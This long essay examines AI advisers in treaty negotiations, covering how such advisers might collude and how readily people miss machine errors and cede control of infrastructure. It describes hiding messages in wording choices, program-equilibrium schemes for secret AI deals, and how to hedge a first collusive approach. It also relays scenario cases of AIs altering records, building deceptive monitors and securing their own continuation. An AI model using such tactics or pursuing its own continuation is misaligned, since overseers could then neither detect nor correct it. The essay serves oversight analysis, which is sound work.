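The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus. At least that many would prefer Opus by chance about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that they could tell the difference. The participants were colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls, and a foreign ministry would examine a treaty much more closely. Still, a small country with a weaker adviser could get consistently worse terms across hundreds of technical clauses and consider each clause fair.

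### Bargaining between simulated states

Models are much less accommodating in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. The options ranged from surrender to a full nuclear exchange, with diplomacy and conventional war in between. Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time.

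The pattern of the mismatches is more worrying than the rate. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had said it would. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. Payne's games suggest that if a government first tested an AI-run agreement on something minor, such as fishing quotas, the AI's good conduct would be weak evidence that it could be trusted with missiles.

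The games also offered eight kinds of concession, from a small one to complete surrender, and no model chose any. Treaties require concessions, but these games had a winner and a loser and no treaty to sign, so the result doesn't necessarily rule the models out as negotiators. The models in Qian and colleagues' trading games conceded readily, so the rules of the game seem to matter at least as much as the model. Payne also had no human players in the same games for comparison, and people bluff in war games too.

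Instructions can also matter a lot. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a small model playing France in Diplomacy, telling it to attack and explaining how, its wins rose from 3 games out of 10 to 9. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, people who told their agents to bargain hard did no better than anyone else. This is probably because the Diplomacy instructions contained strategic advice. A ministry that only told its AI adviser to be tough might gain nothing, while a few pages of good guidance could change the outcome and give whoever wrote them a hidden influence on the talks.

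What negotiators say has a modest connection with their success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared human players' messages with their results. Players who discussed specific moves and built rapport tended to gain territory. A statistical model given a player's tactics could predict whether they would gain territory with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models used a different mix of tactics, but training on human games made their style more like people's.

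Real treaties often have dozens of parties who commit themselves step by step. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built games of this kind, some from a climate negotiation exercise, and found that no single method of play did best across all of them. *TradeWar* (2026) simulates trade talks between AI agents and warns that better methods of strategic persuasion could be misused in real diplomacy. None of these experiments put an AI adviser beside a professional diplomat and measured how much the final text changed. They show that AI can bargain competently and that the better model tends to win. This makes AI influence over a treaty plausible, but the experiments don't show how large that influence would be.

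### What a hidden deal would need

Two AI advisers on opposite sides would first need a secret way to communicate. In the AI Futures Project's stories, they contact each other directly or plant hints in public writing. Treaty talks offer a simpler route, because the delegations already exchange drafts. Suppose an annex contains 500 places where two wordings mean the same thing, such as "shall ensure" and "must ensure". Five such choices give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, enough to encode any letter of the alphabet, so the annex could carry a secret message of 100 letters.

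The usual defence against hidden messages is to have someone else reword the text. That works badly for treaties, where delegates may have argued for a week over one verb. The delegations could instead agree beforehand on standard wording for common phrases, which would leave fewer choices of wording that could carry a message. To communicate secretly, the AI advisers would need a shared code. Two copies of one model might arrive at the same code independently, but two unrelated models would have to find a way to arrange one.

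Even brief messages between AI systems can affect how they act. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models played nations in a repeated game and could send each other one short sentence before each move. The messages were not binding, but they made play more stable.

AI systems can sometimes collude without a communication channel. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices high and to punish any program that undercut the others. Nobody had told them to, and they could not communicate. However, they learned this over a huge number of repeated rounds, and governments do not negotiate the same treaty thousands of times.

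The advisers would also need compatible goals, though not identical ones, since two people who want different things can trade. If each adviser only wants its own government to get more electricity, one side's gain is the other's loss and they have no reason to strike a hidden deal. But if each also wants to stay in use, both gain from a clause that makes the AI systems running the grid hard to replace. Either adviser could propose the clause for plausible technical reasons and the other could accept it, and the governments might never realise that their advisers had an interest of their own.

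Finally, each adviser would need a reason to trust the other to keep its side of the deal. Criminals can threaten each other and governments can retaliate, but a betrayed AI adviser may already have been switched off. Game theory offers a possible solution that people can't use.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Suppose two advisers, A and B, have secretly agreed to help each other. Each can keep the deal or betray it, for instance by reporting the other and taking the credit. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth, first to A and then to B.

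| | B keeps the deal | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A and B each get more by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described what changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Suppose A submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal; otherwise betray." If B submits the same program, both keep the deal and get 3 each. If B submits anything else, A's program betrays, and B can get at most 1. Neither side can do better by switching programs, so the pair is stable. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

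Requiring an exact match is fragile, because one extra space in B's code would ruin the deal. Later researchers found sturdier versions. In one, by Caspar Oesterheld, the two programs don't have to be the same. Each keeps the deal outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain with "keep the deal", so the chain lasts about 20 levels on average. That answer then passes back up to the top, and both programs keep the deal. An opponent that always broke the deal would get 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much worse than the 3 each side gets when both keep it.

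The result shows only that such a deal is possible in principle. Two programs that always betray are also stable, since neither gains by being the only one to keep the deal. Modern AI models consist of billions of numbers rather than a short program, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers whether a model will keep a deal. A also needs a way to verify that the code it reads is the code that will run, since a ministry could show one model and use another.

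Governments would normally keep the inner workings of their AI advisers secret from each other, which would also block this route to a hidden deal. The route could reopen if both delegations bought the same commercial model. Each adviser could then guess that the other was a copy of itself without reading anything, though it still wouldn't know the other's instructions. The route could also reopen if a treaty required each side to open its models to the other's inspection, as some verification plans might. A rival AI that helped with the inspection would then get the access it needed. Human inspectors would have the same access but might understand much less of what they saw.

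### Drexler's case against collusion

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks people worry too much about AI systems colluding. In a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, he argues that whether very capable systems can collude depends on how people set them up. Coordination will be hard if the systems are trained differently, do narrow jobs and share no memory. For example, one system might draft a treaty clause while another, from a different company, is rewarded for finding faults in it. With several such critics, a single honest one can expose a deception.

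The first message would be especially dangerous to send. Suppose an adviser would gain *G* from a successful deal and lose *L* if exposed, and thinks the other adviser will join with probability *q*. Making an approach is worthwhile only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, so *q* must be greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the adviser has to be more than 90% sure that the other will join. A government could make it less sure by sending false offers from time to time, as police do in a sting. An adviser could respond by hinting so vaguely that it could deny having proposed a deal. If that reduced the loss from exposure to the value of the deal, any chance above 50% would be enough.

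Drexler's approach suits treaty talks because a government can use it without the other side's consent. In the electricity example, South could use one model to negotiate and another, from an unrelated company, to look for clauses that served the machines. This second model would have no contact with North's adviser and would keep no memory from one day to the next. A hidden deal between the two main advisers would then have to escape its notice.

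However, this setup makes the advisers less useful. Talks can last for years, and an adviser that forgot everything overnight would be at a disadvantage against one that remembered every remark. A specialist in reserve plants might miss a trade between reserve plants and fishing rights. The same pressures that lead ministries to delegate would push them towards a few general systems with long memories, which Drexler wants to avoid. In 2026, AI agents also coordinated without permission although their developers had meant to keep them apart, so advisers that are meant to be separate may still coordinate.

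People also have to believe the critic. In Steven Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, the American government isolates copies of two rival models from their fellow copies and has each model test the other. The aligned model, Elara-3, correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the evidence against Agent-4 is strong enough for the President to shut it down. Chinese experts read the published results with the help of Deep-1, which is secretly Agent-4's ally, and doubt them. In this scenario, Drexler's method barely works for the American government, which has an honest critic, and fails for the Chinese government, whose critic is colluding with Agent-4.

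Drexler's argument seems stronger for the systems governments could buy today, when several companies compete and a ministry can still choose how to combine their models. It would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, or if advisers became so much better than people that officials could no longer judge their disputes. The argument also would not cover some collusion, such as two advisers each supporting a clause that suits them both. They would exchange no messages that could be intercepted, so a critic could catch the collusion only by asking whom the clause serves.

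### What would settle it

A fairly cheap experiment could measure how much an AI adviser influences a treaty's text. Experienced diplomats would negotiate a mock treaty, some with no AI, some with an ordinary AI adviser, and some with an AI adviser secretly instructed to get a particular clause included, such as a ten-year notice period for withdrawal. If the clause appeared no more often in the third group's treaties than in the others, fears of steering would look exaggerated, at least for that generation of models. If it appeared in most of the third group's treaties, even a single misaligned adviser would be a serious danger. Ministries could also record which clauses in real agreements began as an AI's suggestion and what officials changed before signing.

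Collusion is harder to test. Researchers could assign the best models from different companies to opposing delegations, let them communicate, and design the game so that both models would gain from a clause that hurt the people they represented. They would count how often a model proposed a secret deal and how often the other reported it, then repeat the test with copies of one model, with and without memory. If models from rival companies kept making such deals and hiding them, Drexler's confidence would be hard to defend. Finding no collusion would prove less, because a model that recognised the test might behave well during it and still collude in real talks.

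## Would people notice?

A clause that quietly favoured the machines would do little harm if somebody spotted it in time and could stop it. In the invented electricity agreement between North and South, South's new minister spotted the problem but signed anyway, because leaving meant years of blackouts. The critics in *AI 2027* warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but almost nobody agrees with them. The Chinese leaders in the story of the decoy treaty don't notice until about two years after installing the chips that will help to overthrow them.

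Better inspection might have saved the Chinese leaders, but the critics needed evidence that other people would accept, and South needed spare power stations. Most of the research concerns a simpler failure, in which a person misses a machine's mistake. This research comes from hospitals, software companies and online surveys, so applying it to treaty negotiators takes some guesswork.

### Warnings that come from the machine

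A government learns how an agreement is working mainly from reports. Reports are the sensing part of control, and Chin and colleagues point out that sensing can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an indicator that lags behind events or is too coarse to show the problem. If AI systems also compile the figures, write the summaries and run the safety tests, a fault in those systems can hide the evidence of that fault.

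Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which an AI called Agent-5 designs much of the system meant to monitor it. Engineers can still read all the code in the data centre, but they can't understand it. Agent-5 also builds them a tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every trial, but then wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

Governments have been deceived in a simpler way before. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries, and for decades they read many of its customers' messages. Some customers grew suspicious, but an embassy that wanted to warn its capital about the machines might well have had to use one to send the warning. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992, but the full story came out only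 in 2020.

People also treat the absence of an AI warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it is a poor guide to ordinary clinics. But it suggests that if an AI summary marked twelve clauses of an annex for attention, legislators might read the rest less carefully than they would without a summary.

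Safety tests are less reassuring than they once were, because recent models often recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Arms inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check the reading themselves, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring what an AI system is trying to do.

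### More output than people can check

Even an honest system can produce more than people can review. Programmers have met this problem early because many companies expect a colleague to review each code change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company reached that goal in ten months. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

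The company coped mainly by automating review. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90% of changes as AI work. The share of changes that any human reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review had risen from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and they approved about half of all changes without comment throughout. The official target counted finished changes, so it measured the gain in speed but not the shift from human to automated review.

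The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, so a sceptic could fairly conclude that the missing reviews had been of little use. But that measure covers only the faults that somebody noticed. A software company can also undo a bad change the same afternoon, whereas a country might take ten years to discover that a treaty's rationing formula was bad, and might then need the other country's consent to change it.

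Other companies have had similar trouble. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more changes, the average change was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide the review. Much of what they knew about AI's work therefore came from other AI tools, although 89% checked whether AI comments on a change were valid.

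A treaty annex could overwhelm its readers in the same way. A delegation with 20 experts who can each check 25 pages a day needs four days for an annex of 2,000 pages. If the AI advisers produce a new version every night, the experts will never finish one. They could read only the changes, but a new definition on page 30 may alter what a formula on page 1,600 does. Governments could insist on shorter annexes and fewer versions, though this would slow the talks. Slowing down a grid would be harder, because it sometimes has to respond within seconds, and people can then only read a record of what the machine has already done.

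### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' share from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, no patient's health depended on the result, and real products make far fewer errors.

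Some specialists have resisted bad advice much better. Pathology specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate must be higher for wrong advice alone, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

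In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets made a choice, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. They were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not prove that.

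The pathologists, like the cadets, made their own judgments before seeing any advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion beside the image. This may explain some of the gap between the two groups of doctors, though their tasks and error rates also differed. A delegation could easily adopt the safer order by having its experts write down what they think a clause does before they read the AI's explanation.

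Teaching people about AI may not be enough for them to notice its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than the rest. Since they had all taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Ministers have always depended on advisers who could mislead them, but now copies of one model can give every ministry the same wrong advice on the same day.

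Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A treaty's AI could therefore become harder to supervise as it improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Correcting a treaty clause would take a great deal of extra effort if it meant reopening a bargain with another country.

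Distrusting machines can be just as dangerous as trusting them too much, so an official who overruled every machine on principle would be a poor safeguard. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the correct identification from the ship's combat system.

### Losing the ability to check

People who stop doing a task may also lose the ability to judge whether a machine is doing it well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool in the three months after. A change in the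 mix of patients could explain some of that fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of an AI tool. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The inexperienced doctors also did no worse afterwards. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, which makes their trial the better evidence, but with so few doctors it could have missed a modest decline.

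On simpler tasks, using AI can affect people's own performance within a quarter of an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in which people did worse at fractions after their AI assistant was removed. The first trial may have overstated the gap, because weaker participants could use the AI to pass a screening test that removed similar people from the group without AI. With a fairer screening test and 585 people, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with 71% for those who had used AI and 77% for those who had not.

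How people used the assistant seems to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it. Officials who ask an adviser to explain a formula may therefore keep more of their judgement than those who only ask whether to accept it. None of these studies lasted as long as one term of the electricity agreement, so how quickly its operators lose their skills is still a guess.

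### Talking people out of their doubts

An AI adviser might not need to hide a harmful clause if it could persuade officials that the clause was harmless. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Models told simply to persuade moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an official with no time to check those claims could be persuaded by false ones.

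People sometimes act on these conversations too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 14,779 people that talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. An AI adviser might therefore focus on getting a friendly minister to sign this week, without waiting for another review, rather than on changing a hostile minister's mind. However, signing a petition is far easier than signing a treaty, and ministers have lawyers to advise them.

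People can also trust an adviser without obeying it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Yet the donation decisions of people advised by AI were no different from those of people who had talked to a human or received no advice.

All these participants had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday chatbot use. The researchers recruited 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income,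 a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. One openly persuasive conversation moved a different group by 0.36 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote on a specific payment, the two effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

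Because the secret campaign had few opportunities, Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested questions about economics, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation in which basic income came up. This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots could quietly persuade a whole electorate to support a treaty. It is less reassuring about officials, who might ask their AI adviser about the treaty every day.

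A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to the officials' situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A minister would also hear from colleagues and opponents, so the effect on a real decision could be smaller. But it could also build up over months of talks, which nobody has tested.

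### Trust where nobody can check

A long run of success may do more than any argument to make people trust AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people grow more confident with every week that passes without a betrayal. Whether that confidence is reasonable depends on whether a dangerous AI would act any differently during that time.

Suppose the public starts with a 20% suspicion that the AI running a treaty is untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy AI would cause visible trouble in 30% of years, the chance that it causes none for five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. After five quiet years the suspicion should therefore fall to (0.2 × 0.17) ÷ (0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8), or about 4%, which makes those years strong evidence against ordinary faults. But they are almost no evidence against an AI that is waiting for a better moment, because it would also avoid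 visible trouble. If that is the kind of AI people suspect, their suspicion should still be 20%.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a "legitimacy paradox". Institutions hand decisions to AI partly because a machine with a known objective looks fairer than an administrator with personal opinions. This apparent fairness is most convincing in fields too complex for people to check, so trust may be greatest where nobody can tell whether the machine deserves it. For example, two governments sharing electricity would each object to an official from the other country, but both might accept a formula that neither fully understood.

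The paper argues for the paradox but doesn't measure it. Research has found that people supervise automation less closely when it is accurate, which fits the idea. But accurate systems do deserve more trust, and if a formula favoured one country, the other would soon become suspicious. The paradox is most plausible for harms that affect both countries alike.

A right to object can add to the false confidence. The paper describes a hypothetical public register where people file complaints about the machine's decisions, and AI auditors review them and uphold hardly any. Citizens see a working procedure and assume somebody is in charge. Elections and budgets go on as before, and each step that takes power away from them can be small and lawful, as every renewal of the electricity agreement was.

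An example in Sánchez's review shows how people can use a faulty rule every day without noticing the fault. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors had seen the alarms one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall pattern.

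Another program chose patients for extra care by how much the health system had spent on them. Because the system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program passed over many Black patients. The electricity agreement's rationing formula similarly measures need by the money a customer would lose. An operator could watch it every night and see it doing what the text required. In both medical cases, outsiders with access to the records found the fault, but only after the programs were in wide use.

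### The cost of false alarms

People who see a danger may not be believed if their earlier warnings did not come true. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock-market crashes have not come true, so the public dismisses the warnings about Agent-5 as well. People joke about safety researchers, some of whom admit that they were wrong. Real intelligence services have made the same mistake. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its military alert for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egyptian troops massed again in October, Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely until almost the last moment, partly because of the earlier false alarm.

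Automatic checking could produce many more false alarms. If a treaty had 2,000 clauses, two of them harmful, a program that flagged 90% of harmful clauses and 5% of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms and at most two true ones. Officials would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Sending the flagged clauses to a second, unrelated program with the same error rates would leave about five false alarms while still catching 81% of the harmful clauses. A copy of the first program would flag the same 100 again.

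### How hidden things come out

Large secret projects are hard to hide, and rival states look for them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that breached a treaty on missile defence, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. An undeclared data centre would be similarly exposed because it needs power lines, cooling and builders.

Laboratories that violate a treaty can stay largely hidden for years. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments had suspicions but understood the scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. We therefore can't count on a quick leak, even when thousands of people are involved. If only AI systems knew the secret, no human insider could reveal it, and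 a leak would depend on one of the systems reporting it or leaving a record that people could read.

Competing AI systems might expose the problem in place of a defector. A company would win customers if it could show that a rival's model was giving slanted advice, and a government would have good reason to publicise faults in the other side's AI. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system sees what Agent-5 is doing but has more to gain from a deal than from raising the alarm. Drexler argues for using many separate critics, which would address this as long as at least one of them is honest and somebody believes it.

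Several real incidents came to light quickly. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where they were too out of place to miss. The security incident at Hugging Face became public soon enough to shape the debate about AI in September 2026. Deception designed to fool a test can go unnoticed for longer. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on the road.

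These discoveries are evidence against the idea that machines could hide anything they liked. But they are a biased sample, because they leave out the incidents nobody found, and the clumsiest incidents are the most likely to be found. They are much more reassuring about secret buildings and erratic behaviour than about a slanted clause in a public text, which would leave no hidden site to photograph and no odd conduct to report.

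### Signs a government could track

Chin and colleagues cite a proposal for seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. All seven concern a model's behaviour. A machine that faithfully enforced a treaty against the wishes of both publics might trigger none of them, so governments would also need to watch their own institutions.

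The paper on policy myopia suggests measuring how long people take to reach a decision compared with the machine, because a widening gap makes people look like an obstacle. It also suggests tracking how long experts stay in jobs aimed at preventing trouble, whether agencies can still coordinate without AI, and how often anyone challenges the machine's recommendations. The share of challenges that succeed would also be worth publishing, since a register full of challenges could look healthy even if all of them had been rejected.

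Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors overrule an AI and testing how well they work without it. A falling rate of overrides could mean that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped questioning it. Testers can find out which by planting errors. Airport security services already use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records which ones the screeners miss. Grid inspectors could likewise slip 50 bad recommendations a year into a simulator. If operators caught 40 of them in the first year and only 25 in the fifth, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

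Inspectors can estimate how many faults nobody has found, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in an annex and a second team finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate holds only if the teams work independently. Two teams that relied on the same AI would tend to find the same faults and wrongly conclude that hardly any were left.

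Such figures should not come from the system they describe. Each country could keep its own meters on the main lines, have staff read some of them by hand, and run part of the grid without AI for a day each year. The treaty could also specify what a bad result would trigger, such as compulsory retraining before the next renewal. South and North had such an indicator at their second renewal, when the operators' success rate had fallen, but they took it as a reason to let the operators go.

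## How much infrastructure and wealth could machines come to control?

How much machines control depends both on what they are allowed to do without human approval and on whether people could manage without them. When North and South laid off their grid operators, the dispatch software gained no new legal powers, but the two countries became less able to run their grids without it.

### Four levels of control

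At the lowest level, AI advises. A program forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity, and an engineer decides which power stations to start. At the second level, AI acts with approval. The program prepares the order and sends it once the engineer agrees. At the third level, the program starts the station itself unless the engineer watching it intervenes. At the fourth level, no human could run the system without the AI.

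A treaty can provide for advice, approval or a right to intervene. The fourth level can arise without anyone agreeing to it, because it depends on staff, skills and equipment. A grid company could reach it with software that only gives advice, if its engineers could no longer work out a safe schedule without it.

Approval can also become a formality. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 still asks permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, and the authorities almost always grant it.

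Power grids, stock exchanges and warships relied on automatic control long before modern AI. About every five minutes, Texas's grid software works out how much each power station should produce, a calculation no team could do by hand. But engineers wrote the software's rules and can explain its results. A program that learned its rules from data could be just as useful but much harder to repair.

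### Electricity grids and data centres

Grid operators mostly use AI for advice. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, describes two of its machine-learning tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts the charge in batteries and the power that large flexible customers will draw, and the other flags unusual prices. It expects to find more uses, but thinks the probabilistic nature of large language models limits their reliability in critical work.

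California's grid operator, CAISO, uses AI to check requests to take power stations and lines out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO staff Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described the trial version as a co-pilot whose suggestions would stay advisory. By 2026 the software was in daily use, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at the company that built it. Analysts take about 40 hours in total to review a day's outages. Each night, the AI agents go through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Spending even two minutes on each of 500 requests would take the reviewers almost 17 hours, which means much of the time saved depends on trusting the software.

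More AI is coming to grid control rooms. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. But an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

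Official guidance favours keeping people involved in running operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves and switches. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners from five other countries. The NSA (2025), the American signals-intelligence agency, announced it on 3 December 2025. The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also says that every AI process should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control.

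The agencies also describe how AI can enter infrastructure without anyone deciding to hand over control. Some manufacturers now build AI, such as models that predict changes in a grid's frequency, into the equipment they sell, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to demand details about these features and keep the ability to turn them off. This advice is not binding, and a treaty could require buyers to do the opposite.

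Data centres matter especially because AI runs in them. An AI system that controlled their power and cooling would have some control over every other system inside. In its annual industry survey, Uptime Institute (2025) found that most operators would let AI analyse sensor data or predict when machines need maintenance, but not control equipment or change its configuration. The 2026 survey found the same preference for low-risk uses. According to Techstrong IT's *Survey*, the share of operators who believe that AI reduces human error fell by 11 points to 40%.

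Some companies have been bolder. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits that engineers had set. Staff could take back control at any time, which puts the system at the third level.

### Telephone networks

Telecommunications companies have gone further than grid operators. Their industry association, TM Forum, rates automation on its own scale from 0 to 5. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes Level 4 as a stage at which software detects a problem, finds the cause, and chooses and applies a remedy, while people still set the goal. This corresponds to AI that acts unless stopped, though people may still be able to run the network without it.

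A Level 4 rating also covers only one job in one part of a network. Australia's NBN Co earned one in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. The system predicts the problem, applies a fix and undoes it if necessary, normally without human help. By then TM Forum had awarded 40 such ratings to 17 operators.

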